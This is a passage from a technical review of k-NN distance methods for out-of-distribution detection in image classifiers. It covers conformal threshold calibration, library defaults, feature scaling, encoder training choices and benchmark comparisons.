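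Density estimation helps explain why such a small sample is enough. Reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10 raises the random error of the density estimate from about 3% to about 32%. But if the effective dimension is five, a 32% error in density is only about a 6% error in distance, which changes the decision only for inputs that were already close to the threshold. The error matters more when selecting boundary samples, because distances at a flat edge in five dimensions are only about 15% larger than in the interior. A random 1% of ImageNet contains only about 13 images per class, so sampling each class separately is safer.

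The times in the table are for exact search. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a vector search library, with an index that compares the input with every stored vector. For the full ImageNet set, that takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per picture. They mention that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

*ANN Search* (2026) defines approximate search as returning $k$ vectors that may not be the true $k$ nearest. The Faiss documentation gives the example of a method that is wrong 10% of the time but runs ten times faster or uses a tenth of the memory. If the search misses some neighbours but calculates distances exactly, the $k$-th distance it returns is never smaller than the true one, which is the radius of the smallest ball around the input that contains $k$ reference vectors. With a threshold based on exact distances,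 missed neighbours can therefore cause extra false alarms, but they cannot make the detector miss an OOD input that exact search would have caught.

Missing some neighbours may increase the measured distance only slightly when $k$ is large. If the search misses one in ten, the 1,000th vector it finds is roughly the true 1,111th, which in five dimensions is about 2% farther away than the true 1,000th. Methods that compress the stored vectors to save memory can make distances either too small or too large. In both cases, the developer should set the threshold with the same index that the detector will use.

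### Why the threshold needs held-out data

Setting the threshold from the reference vectors' own k-NN distances can make the detector flag too many new ID images. The encoder learned from the reference images and may group them more tightly than new ID images, which would then tend to have larger distances.

Rainey and colleagues set their threshold this way, aiming to flag 1% of ID images. On 10,000 new images with the same kind of added noise, their detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7%, depending on the network and on $k$. The new images showed the targets from a slightly higher angle than the training images, which may account for part of the excess. A network that fits its training images more closely could produce even more false alarms.

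DataEval, a library for evaluating datasets, also sets its threshold from the reference set by default, at the 95th percentile of that set's own scores.

A held-out ID set avoids the problem. Developers who also want to compare values of $k$ or encoders should use a separate set for that, because choosing based on the held-out distances can make those distances unrepresentative of new inputs.

### Conformal calibration

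Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold so that the false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, has a guaranteed limit. The method works with any score, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the version for outlier detection. With $n$ held-out distances and a target rate $\alpha$, sort the distances from smallest to largest and use the one in position

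$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 held-out distances and a target of 5%, this is 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest distance.

This works because, if a new ID input comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 held-out ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when all the distances are put in order. The detector flags it only in places 952 to 1,001, so the chance of a flag is 50 in 1,001, or 4.995%. Using the 950th distance as the threshold would raise that chance to 51 in 1,001, or 5.09%, slightly above the target.

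Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. For distances, it is

$$p(z) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out distances} \ge r_k(z)}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags an input if $p(z) \le \alpha$. This makes scores from different encoders comparable: a p-value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of ID inputs are at least as far out. The smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm target of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out examples; with fewer, the detector can never flag anything. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, print the formula with the inequality reversed for a score that is larger for OOD inputs, so anyone copying it should check the direction.

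#### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The held-out examples must also be independent of the training data, as Novello and colleagues state, so the reference vectors can't serve as held-out examples.

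A new camera or a different mix of classes can break exchangeability. In experiments by Rainey and colleagues, the detector with the 1% target flagged 45% to 94% of simulated radar images without the added noise, although the networks classified at least 91% of these images correctly. Whether those were false alarms depends on what the user wants to detect, but a threshold set on noisy images doesn't hold for clean ones.

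Even under exchangeability, the 5% is an average over all ID inputs. Suppose 2% of them belong to a rare class, and the detector flags 30% of that class and 4.4% of everything else. The overall rate is 4.9%, which meets the target even though the rate for the rare class is far above it. A developer can check for this by calculating the rate for each class separately, if there are enough held-out examples.

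The guarantee does not limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, because the calculation uses only ID distances. A detector that scored inputs at random would also meet the target of flagging about 5% of ID inputs, but it would flag only about 5% of OOD inputs, so its FPR95 would be about 95%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies conformal calibration to a robot's predictions of future states and also limits its guarantee to in-distribution data.

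#### How much one calibration set can be off

The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets that a developer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate can be higher or lower, and it stays that way for as long as the developer keeps the threshold. Novello and colleagues give the distribution of the true rate, which is $\text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For 1,000 held-out examples and a 5% target, it is Beta(50, 951). Larger sets bring the rate closer to the target:

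| Held-out examples | Distance used as threshold | Range of true rates for 95% of held-out sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th smallest | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st smallest | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st smallest | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 extra SVHN images. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a 10% threshold with each, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution. In a robotics application, *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) reports a rate of 4.4% for a threshold calibrated to 4%.

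With 1,000 held-out examples, nearly half of all possible held-out sets give a threshold that flags more than 5% of in-distribution inputs. A developer who needs more certainty can set the threshold at the 962nd smallest distance instead of the 951st, so that fewer than 5% of held-out sets give a rate above 5%. The average rate then falls to 3.9%, but the detector will miss somewhat more OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues construct p-values for which the limit holds at every threshold simultaneously, with a chosen probability. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a similar guarantee for OOD detection, provided the calibration set is large enough.

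#### Many inputs at once

The p-values of new inputs are not independent, because they are all computed from the same held-out set. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into a single test, assumes independence, so it can be unreliable for testing whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm for 20.5% of purely ID batches.

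By contrast, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which neither FPR95 nor a fixed 5% threshold controls. To keep that expected share at or below $q$, the procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $i\,q/m$, and flags the first $i$ inputs.

The procedure can need a large held-out set, though. With 10,000 inputs, $q = 10\%$ and 1,000 held-out examples, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so $i$ must be at least 100. The procedure therefore flags either at least 100 inputs or none, and 50 extremely distant inputs among 9,950 ordinary ones would probably not be flagged.

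### What current libraries compute

Several software libraries offer a k-NN detector, but their default scores differ. The code in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* uses only the single nearest neighbour. detectors and scio's *KNN* use the $k$-th, while Cleanlab and DataEval average over $k$ neighbours:

| Library | Score | Default distance | Scales vectors to length 1 | Default k |
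|---|---|---|---|---|
| pytorch-ood | Nearest neighbour | Euclidean | No | 1, fixed |
| detectors | $k$-th neighbour; average optional | Squared Euclidean | Yes | 10 |
| scio | $k$-th neighbour | Euclidean | Yes | None listed |
| Cleanlab | Average of $k$ | Cosine, above three dimensions | Not needed for cosine | 10 |
| DataEval | Average of $k$ | Cosine | Not needed for cosine | 10 |

The pytorch-ood documentation describes its detector as an implementation of the method by Sun and colleagues, but the detector sets $k$ to 1 and leaves any scaling to the developer's encoder. The scio detector joins the features of all recorded layers into one vector, so it matches the published method only if the network records just its penultimate features. The detectors library lets a developer keep only a random share of the reference set, but it doesn't reduce $k$ to match.

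If the vectors have length 1, the $k$-th Euclidean distance, its square and the $k$-th cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) all rank inputs the same way, but averages of these distances over the neighbours may rank them differently. Suppose input A has two neighbours at Euclidean distances 0.1 and 0.7, and input B has two at 0.45. The average Euclidean distance is 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B, so B looks more suspicious. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so its average is 0.125 for A and about 0.101 for B, and A looks more suspicious because squaring gives more weight to the farther neighbours. The averaging option in detectors averages squared distances, so it ranks inputs the same way as the average cosine distance.

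Squared distances can also cause mistakes with thresholds. Faiss' Euclidean option returns the squared distance, according to its *File MetricType.h*. *The Faiss library* (2024) explains that the library omits measures that would only repeat an existing ranking. In the circle example, a test point at 35 degrees has a k-NN distance of 0.347, above a threshold of 0.174. Its squared distance is 0.121, so a developer who compared the Faiss output with the same threshold would accept the point. Libraries also differ in the direction of the score. A high score means "more OOD" in pytorch-ood and DataEval, but Cleanlab converts its averages to scores between 0 and 1, where a low score indicates an outlier.

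Matching $k$ and the layer is not enough to reproduce a published result. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, Sun and colleagues used penultimate features and $k = 50$, and report an FPR95 of 28.0% for an ordinary classifier. A demonstration in oodeel's *Deep KNN method* uses the same datasets, layer and $k$, but reports 3.4%. The two tests used different networks, and the demonstration's was less accurate, at 92.8% compared with 94.2%.

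## Choosing and preparing the features

A k-NN detector can only use differences that the encoder preserves, so the most important choices are how to train the encoder, which layer to read, and how to scale its output.

### Scaling to unit length

The ImageNet detector of Sun and colleagues fails almost completely unless each feature vector is divided by its length. On their contrastively trained encoder, this scaling lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points to 38.47%, which implies an FPR95 of about 99.5% without it. Random scores would give 95%, so unscaled distance did slightly worse than chance at this threshold.

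Their explanation is that ID vectors tend to be longer than OOD vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose every reference vector has length 10. An ID input has length 10 and is 60 degrees from its $k$-th neighbour. An OOD input has length 5 and is 70 degrees from its $k$-th neighbour. The raw distances are 10.0 for the ID input and 9.5 for the OOD input, so the OOD input wrongly appears closer to the reference data. After scaling each vector to length 1, the distances are 1.00 for the ID input and 1.15 for the OOD input, so the OOD input is correctly ranked as farther away.

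The explanation also holds only if the ID vectors point in fairly different directions. With angles of 20 and 30 degrees instead of 60 and 70, the raw distances are 3.5 and 6.2, which rank the two inputs correctly. Raw distance could also be unreliable if the ID vectors vary greatly in length, because a vector of length 15 is at least 5 away from any vector of length 10.

Scaling also removes the vectors' length, which helps to separate ID from OOD inputs. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues therefore scale the features during training but not when computing the OOD score. In their CIFAR-10 network, ID vectors had an average length of 0.9 to 1 before scaling, while OOD vectors averaged only 0.15. With softmax confidence as the score, the average FPR95 was 19.7%, compared with 53.4% for an ordinary network. They warn that scaling at the scoring stage would make OOD inputs resemble ID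 inputs.

This advice seems to contradict that of Sun and colleagues because the two groups use different scores. Regmi and colleagues tested scores that depend on the classification layer, such as softmax confidence and energy. With those scores, a short feature vector produces small logits and therefore low confidence, so length helps detection. Raw k-NN distance does not link short vectors to suspicious scores in this way. Developers should scale the features for k-NN distance unless a test on their own encoder shows otherwise.

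### Cross-entropy and contrastive training

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss falls when the correct logit increases relative to the others. Training can increase this difference by making a feature vector longer, without moving it closer to other vectors of its class.

Supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, compares pictures with one another. For picture $i$ in a training batch, let $u_i$ be its vector scaled to length 1, and let $P_i$ be the other pictures of the same class. The loss is

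$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{u_i \cdot u_a/\tau}}$$

where $a$ runs over all other pictures in the batch and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose the batch contains one other picture of the same class, with cosine similarity 0.6, and one picture of another class, with similarity 0.5. The fraction is $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. The loss depends only on directions, which are also all that k-NN distance uses after scaling.

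Sun and colleagues measured k-NN detection with both kinds of encoder:

| ID data | OOD data | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of five datasets | 29.15% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet | Average of four datasets | 54.68% | 38.47% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 59.77% | 30.18% |
| ImageNet | SUN | 68.88% | 48.99% |
| ImageNet | Places | 78.15% | 59.15% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 10.90% | 15.55% |

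SupCon improved detection on every OOD dataset with CIFAR-10, but with ImageNet it made detection worse on Textures. An encoder that gives a large average gain can therefore still be worse for some kinds of OOD input.

The SupCon and cross-entropy encoders differed in more than their loss. On CIFAR-10, the SupCon encoder trained for 500 passes through the data and the cross-entropy encoder for 100, with different learning rates. The SupCon encoder also had higher classification accuracy, 95.07% compared with 94.21%. On ImageNet, the SupCon encoder trained for 700 passes, and the results table shows accuracy rising from 75.08% to 79.10%, although the paper's text gives a gain of 2.45 points. Longer training or a generally better network could account for part of the improvement in detection. To isolate the effect of the loss, a developer would have to train both encoders for the same number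 of passes and compare them at similar accuracy.

### Which layer to use, and whether to clip it

SupCon training applies its loss to the output of a projection head, a small extra network that reduces the penultimate features to 128 numbers. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that the 2,048 penultimate features gave better detection than the projection head's output on all four OOD datasets. They suggest that the larger vector preserves more information. This seems plausible, because the loss trains the head's outputs to agree within a class and does little to preserve other information.

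Earlier layers may preserve still more about texture and colour. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) joined features from the second and fourth stages of a CIFAR-10 network. Using only the fourth stage lowered the average AUROC from 93.66% to 92.70%, with most of the loss on SVHN and almost none on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs of the full method varied by about as much, so the difference could be chance. The method's score also combines Mahalanobis distance with other signals, so the experiment doesn't show that k-NN distance benefits from an earlier layer.

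Clipping the features can improve detection without retraining the encoder. ReAct, which Sun and others published in 2021, replaces every activation above a fixed limit with the limit itself. On the SupCon ImageNet encoder, this reduced the FPR95 of k-NN distance from 38.47% to 26.45% and raised AUROC from 90.91% to 93.76%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to the suppression of unusually high activations in OOD inputs. This explanation makes sense for scores based on logits, where one huge activation can produce false confidence, but it is less obvious for k-NN distance. If ID vectors look like (1, 1, 1, 1) and an OOD vector is (10, 1, 1, 1), the OOD vector points in a very different direction, and clipping at 1 makes it identical to the ID vectors. Clipping must therefore have another effect that outweighs this one, perhaps making the ID vectors more alike. Until someone measures this,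 ReAct is an option to test on each encoder.

### Do compact features help?

Sun and colleagues credit much of the success of k-NN detection to compact features, meaning that images of the same class lie close together. Their evidence for compactness is a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional data, in which the SupCon classes look tighter than the cross-entropy classes. But UMAP doesn't reliably preserve distances, and they didn't measure compactness or vary it while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

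The extreme case of compactness is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the features of each class converge towards their class mean, and the means spread as far apart as possible at equal angles. With 10 classes, the angle between any two means, measured from the overall mean, is about 96 degrees. The 10 means span nine dimensions, so under complete collapse all the variation in a 512-dimensional feature space lies in those nine.

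Encoding ID images very close to their class means can make OOD detection easier or harder. It allows a small distance threshold, so an OOD image that is encoded anywhere else is easy to detect. But the encoder may also map OOD images to the class means, because it no longer represents whatever made them different.

Complete collapse would make it impossible to select boundary samples by k-NN distance. All training points in a class would have identical features, so each would have a k-NN distance of zero, provided that $k$ is smaller than the number of points in the class, and none would be nearer the edge than any other. A detector could still work, since the k-NN distance of a new input would be its distance to the nearest class mean.

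#### What the experiments measured

Ray tested compactness directly by adding CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. The network trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD inputs were SVHN pictures, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise. Removing CenterLoss gave the following AUROCs:

| OOD data | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
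| SVHN | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| Random noise | 99.80% | 100% |
| Average | 93.66% | 94.83% |

Ray concludes that CenterLoss "significantly degrades" detection, but this table comes from one run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss gave averages between 92.09% and 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and Ray didn't repeat the version without it. The gap of 1.17 points could therefore be chance. In a neighbouring result, the paper also describes a rise in average AUROC from 93.66% to 93.77% as a decline.

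Ray also didn't use k-NN distance in this comparison. The score came from a small network that combined Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and the entropy of the prediction. The network had trained on some SVHN pictures and noise. One of Ray's two explanations is that tight clusters make the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance numerically unstable. This wouldn't affect k-NN distance, which doesn't use a covariance matrix. The other explanation is that CenterLoss squeezes the space between classes, which could affect k-NN distance too. But by Ray's measure, the separation between classes relative to their spread rose from 2.5 to 7.5.

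By contrast, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that stronger neural collapse was associated with fewer detection errors, but also with features that transferred less well to other tasks.

A 2022 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus connects neural collapse with scaling features to unit length, but later papers disagree about what it found. According to Ray, it shows that scaling causes early neural collapse and improves OOD detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* says it shows that features close to collapse harm detection and that scaling partly offsets this harm. The study's title, *Linking neural collapse and l2 normalization with improved out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks*, fits Ray's account better. Even if Ray's account is right, scaling could improve detection for reasons other than collapse, such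 as removing the effect of length.

#### Weak signals in the remaining directions

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, did test k-NN distance. They argue that collapse leaves most of the variation in the directions that separate the classes, which then mask small but telling differences in the others. Their method, D-KNN, handles the two groups of directions separately:

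1. Scale the features to length 1 and find the directions in which the ID features vary most.
2. Split each vector into the part along those directions and the remainder.
3. Add the overall mean back to each part and scale both results to length 1.
4. Compute a k-NN distance for each part.
5. Subtract the average ID distance from each one and divide by the standard deviation of the ID distances.
6. Take a weighted average of the two results.

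Step 5 makes weak signals detectable. If the ID distances in the remaining directions average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, an OOD input with a distance of 0.030 is ten standard deviations above the average.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, D-KNN reduced FPR95 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 31.3% to 2.3%. The average over seven OOD datasets fell from 36.8% to 26.7%, and about 70% of this drop came from MNIST and EMNIST, which also contains handwritten characters. With ImageNet as the ID data, the average over seven datasets fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%. FPR95 rose on two of the seven, from 11.9% to 15.9% on Textures and from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult OOD pictures.

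Peng and colleagues also prove that the detection error goes to zero under complete collapse, but they assume that the average OOD distance stays a fixed amount above the average ID distance as the ID spread shrinks to zero. The dispute over compactness depends mainly on whether this assumption holds. Rescaling can recover an OOD signal that collapse has only made small, but if training removes the signal from both ID and OOD features, only a different encoder will help.

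These results don't settle whether compact features help k-NN distance. Only Peng and colleagues clearly tested k-NN distance, and they changed how the distance was calculated, not how compact the features were. A direct test would require training several encoders that differ only in how strongly they compress each class, measuring the compression, and running the same k-NN detector on all of them over several random seeds.

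### When all the training pictures are of one kind

The loss of information seems to be most serious when the ID data come from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. It assumes that a picture $x$ consists of class features $x_y$, which determine its label, and independent domain features $x_d$, which show what kind of picture it is. A tissue classifier is trained only on tissue slides, so the features that identify a picture as a tissue slide don't help it predict the label.

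Their model of training is that the network finds a representation $z$ that minimises

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises the network for keeping information about the picture, and the second rewards it for keeping information about the label. Keeping anything about $x_d$ raises the penalty and earns no reward. The best representation that still predicts the label therefore has $I(x_d;z) = 0$, which Yang and colleagues call domain feature collapse.

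The theorem describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the mutual information in their networks. Nor does it fully cover OOD detection, because mutual information over the training distribution describes how $z$ varies among training pictures, and we can infer little from it about how the encoder treats domain features absent from those pictures. The theorem explains why training doesn't reward the encoder for preserving such features, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a given network maps a chest X-ray onto its tissue features.

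#### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Yang and colleagues used 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and playing cards. They removed a third of the classes from each dataset before training and used those classes as in-domain OOD inputs. Out-of-domain inputs came from eight other datasets, including digits, scenes and chest X-rays. They repeated the experiments five times with different classes removed.

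One of the encoders was DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that learned from a large and varied collection of pictures without class labels. In its frozen form, DINOv2 received no training on the ID data, which served only as the reference set. In its fine-tuned form, it continued training as a classifier of the ID classes. The table gives results for k-NN distance, averaged over ten datasets, without a rock dataset that Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier:

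| Encoder | In-domain FPR95 | In-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain FPR95 | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 79.7% | 65.1% | 0.9% | 99.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 75.8% | 25.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 76.1% | 25.8% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 61.5% | 78.0% | 32.9% | 87.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 filter, then fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 75.8% | 2.5% | 99.2% |

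The FPR95 figures are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues. *Beyond the Class Subspace* defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and Yang and colleagues appear to do the same. Lower is still better, and the difference in definition does not affect AUROC.

The two DINOv2 rows are the most informative because they start from the same network. Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes but made the detector much worse at recognising pictures of an entirely different kind, as expected from domain feature collapse. SupCon doesn't prevent the problem here, although its comparison with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 is uneven because the SupCon network was trained from scratch and the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet.

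The frozen encoder has the opposite weakness. Its features easily distinguish a tissue slide from a photograph of a house number, but not one type of tissue from another. DINOv2 may recognise the out-of-domain inputs only because it saw similar pictures during training, so Yang and colleagues added the chest X-rays. With colon tissue as the ID data, the frozen encoder had an FPR95 of 0.1% on these X-rays, compared with 12.4% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

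The abstract of their paper overstates the FPR95 for detecting MNIST digits with a network trained on medical images, giving it as 53%. In the detailed results, 53.0% is the average for softmax confidence over all eight out-of-domain datasets, with colon tissue as the ID data. The figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%, and k-NN distance on the same network reduces it to 26.7%.

#### Using both encoders, or training one to do both jobs

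The last row of the table combines two detectors. The first uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder and rejects an input if the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour exceeds a threshold set so that 99% of the training pictures pass. Inputs that pass go to a second k-NN detector, which uses the fine-tuned encoder. The combination recognises foreign pictures nearly as well as the frozen encoder alone, and its in-domain results are about as good as those of the fine-tuned encoder alone.

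A few outliers in the ID data can raise the threshold and weaken the filter. In the rock dataset, which includes a picture of a marble countertop, the threshold was 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The combined detector's out-of-domain FPR95 on the rock dataset was 52.5%, which fell to 27.9% when the threshold was set at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th. It is therefore worth checking the pictures with the largest distances before setting the threshold.

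*Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes a remedy that needs only one encoder in use. A frozen DINOv2 network acts as a teacher during training. For each training picture, the method takes the teacher's feature vector and removes the directions that separate the class means. What remains describes things like style and texture. The student network learns to classify as usual, while a small extra head learns to predict this remainder from the student's features. The total loss is

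$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\theta$ is the angle between the predicted and actual remainders, and $\lambda$ is 1. The student must therefore preserve information that classification alone would let it drop. After training, the developer discards the teacher and the extra head.

Across eight single-domain datasets, this reduced the out-of-domain FPR95 of k-NN distance on a ResNet-50 from 34.98% to 22.71%, according to the results table; the text gives a slightly larger improvement. In-domain FPR95 fell less, from 70.28% to 68.39%. When the student was also a DINOv2 network, out-of-domain FPR95 fell only from 31.87% to 29.99%, perhaps because a student has less to learn from a teacher of the same design.

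The method also spread the ID features over more directions. For colon tissue, the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variation, rose from 5.2 to 12.1. This supports the idea that ordinary training had suppressed useful directions, though it hadn't erased them completely. In 38 of 40 experiments with ordinary training, OOD features still had more of their length outside the main class directions than ID features did. Rescaling as Peng and colleagues did may therefore recover some of the signal, but nobody appears to have tried D-KNN on these datasets.

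### Choosing an encoder

The best encoder depends on which OOD inputs a developer expects. If the main risk is a picture of the wrong kind, such as a chest X-ray sent to a tissue classifier, a frozen general-purpose encoder is the best starting point and needs no training. An encoder trained on the task is better at detecting new classes of the same kind of picture, but it still doesn't do this well. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, catching 95% of inputs from new classes meant also flagging more than 60% of ordinary inputs, which would be too many false alarms for most uses.

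When both risks matter, the two-stage detector has the strongest results, but it requires running a second network on each input and storing a second reference set. Its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two stages' rates, so a filter that flags 1% of ID inputs and a second detector that flags 4% together flag no more than 5%. Developers who cannot run a second network can try teacher-guided training, but will probably gain less.

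Single-domain results may not carry over to varied ID data such as ImageNet, where "a different kind of picture" has no clear meaning. Sun and colleagues also tested k-NN distance on a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet with cross-entropy. Its average FPR95 over the four OOD datasets was 38.0%, almost the same as that of the SupCon ResNet-50, but the two encoders did badly on different datasets. The transformer had an FPR95 of 7.3% on iNaturalist and 39.9% on Textures, whereas the SupCon network had 30.2% and 15.6%.

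A useful test needs at least two collections of OOD pictures. The first contains classes that the developer has removed from the ID data. The developer trains the encoder without these classes, because the test would be too easy if the encoder had already learned them. If the encoder is frozen, the developer only needs to leave them out of the reference set. The second collection contains OOD pictures from other sources that the system could realistically receive. The developer sets $k$ and the threshold separately for each candidate encoder, using the same held-out ID pictures, and repeats the test with different classes removed.

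The in-domain and out-of-domain results should stay separate, because their mean can lead to the wrong choice of encoder. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the frozen DINOv2 encoder has a mean FPR95 of 40.3% across the two kinds of test, which is lower, and therefore better, than the fine-tuned ResNet-50's 45.1%. But the frozen encoder is the weakest in the table at detecting new classes, so the mean is a poor basis for choosing an encoder when new classes are the main risk.

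## How well the detector works, and what it misses

The fairest way to compare k-NN distance with another score is to run both on the same network, so that only the score differs. Sun and colleagues did this with Mahalanobis distance in 2022. The table gives their average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| ID data | Network | Mahalanobis distance | k-NN distance |
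|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 37.94% | 29.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 16.52% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 87.43% | 54.68% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 63.24% | 38.47% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, cross-entropy | 63.18% | 38.02% |

On the contrastive networks, the Mahalanobis method was a version called SSD+. K-NN distance had the lower average on all five networks. Sun and colleagues say SSD+ did poorly on ImageNet because the dataset's many classes and complexity make the Gaussian assumption less realistic.

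### What the averages hide

On the cross-entropy CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance did better than k-NN distance on three of the five OOD datasets. On SVHN, its FPR95 was 9.24%, compared with 27.97% for k-NN distance. Its average was worse because it nearly failed on the other two datasets, including Places, where its FPR95 was 83.50% and that of k-NN distance was 47.84%.

Sun and colleagues also report that k-NN distance beat the best earlier method on ImageNet by 18.01 percentage points. That figure compares k-NN distance on the contrastive network with ODIN on the cross-entropy network. On the same cross-entropy network, ODIN had an FPR95 of 56.48%, so k-NN distance led by only 1.8 points. Even this small lead came from a single dataset:

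| OOD data | Softmax confidence | Energy | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99% | 55.72% | 59.77% |
| SUN | 70.83% | 59.26% | 68.88% |
| Places | 73.99% | 64.92% | 78.15% |
| Textures | 68.00% | 53.72% | 10.90% |
| Average FPR95 | 66.95% | 58.41% | 54.68% |
| Average without Textures | 66.60% | 59.97% | 68.93% |
| Average AUROC | 81.99% | 86.17% | 84.37% |

Without Textures, k-NN distance would have done worse than softmax confidence. Even with Textures, its average AUROC was lower than the energy score's. Its lead over SSD+ on the contrastive network depends less on Textures, because its false positive rate on the other three datasets averaged 46.1%, compared with 72.2% for SSD+.

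Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores based on the classifier's output did about as badly as chance on the striped pictures in Textures, because the network's confidence was as high on stripes as on in-distribution pictures. K-NN distance doesn't use the classifier's output, so it can still flag a striped picture if its features are unusual.

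### Where the score ranks now

Scaling feature vectors to length 1 made k-NN distance work on ImageNet, and later helped Mahalanobis distance too. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that Mahalanobis distance was unstable on ImageNet, and that a later version with scaled features, Mahalanobis++, solved much of the problem. Part of the 2022 gap between the two methods on the cross-entropy networks may therefore have come from how the features were prepared rather than from the Gaussian assumption.

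*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) compared 21 scores, including k-NN distance and Mahalanobis++. On the most accurate ImageNet classifier tested, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 on seven of 15 collections of OOD pictures, and k-NN distance had the lowest on none. K-NN distance may still have been close behind, since the gap between the best and second-best scores was only two to three points in two cases where the paper reports it.

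OpenOOD is a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same networks and reports near-OOD and more distant inputs separately. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD pictures come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures. The distant ones come from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places. The energy results below are from *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, reproduce the benchmark's k-NN results and add those of their own method, which is also called COMBOOD. All figures are AUROCs:

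| ID data | OOD inputs | Energy | k-NN distance | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.6% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distant | 91.2% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.9% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
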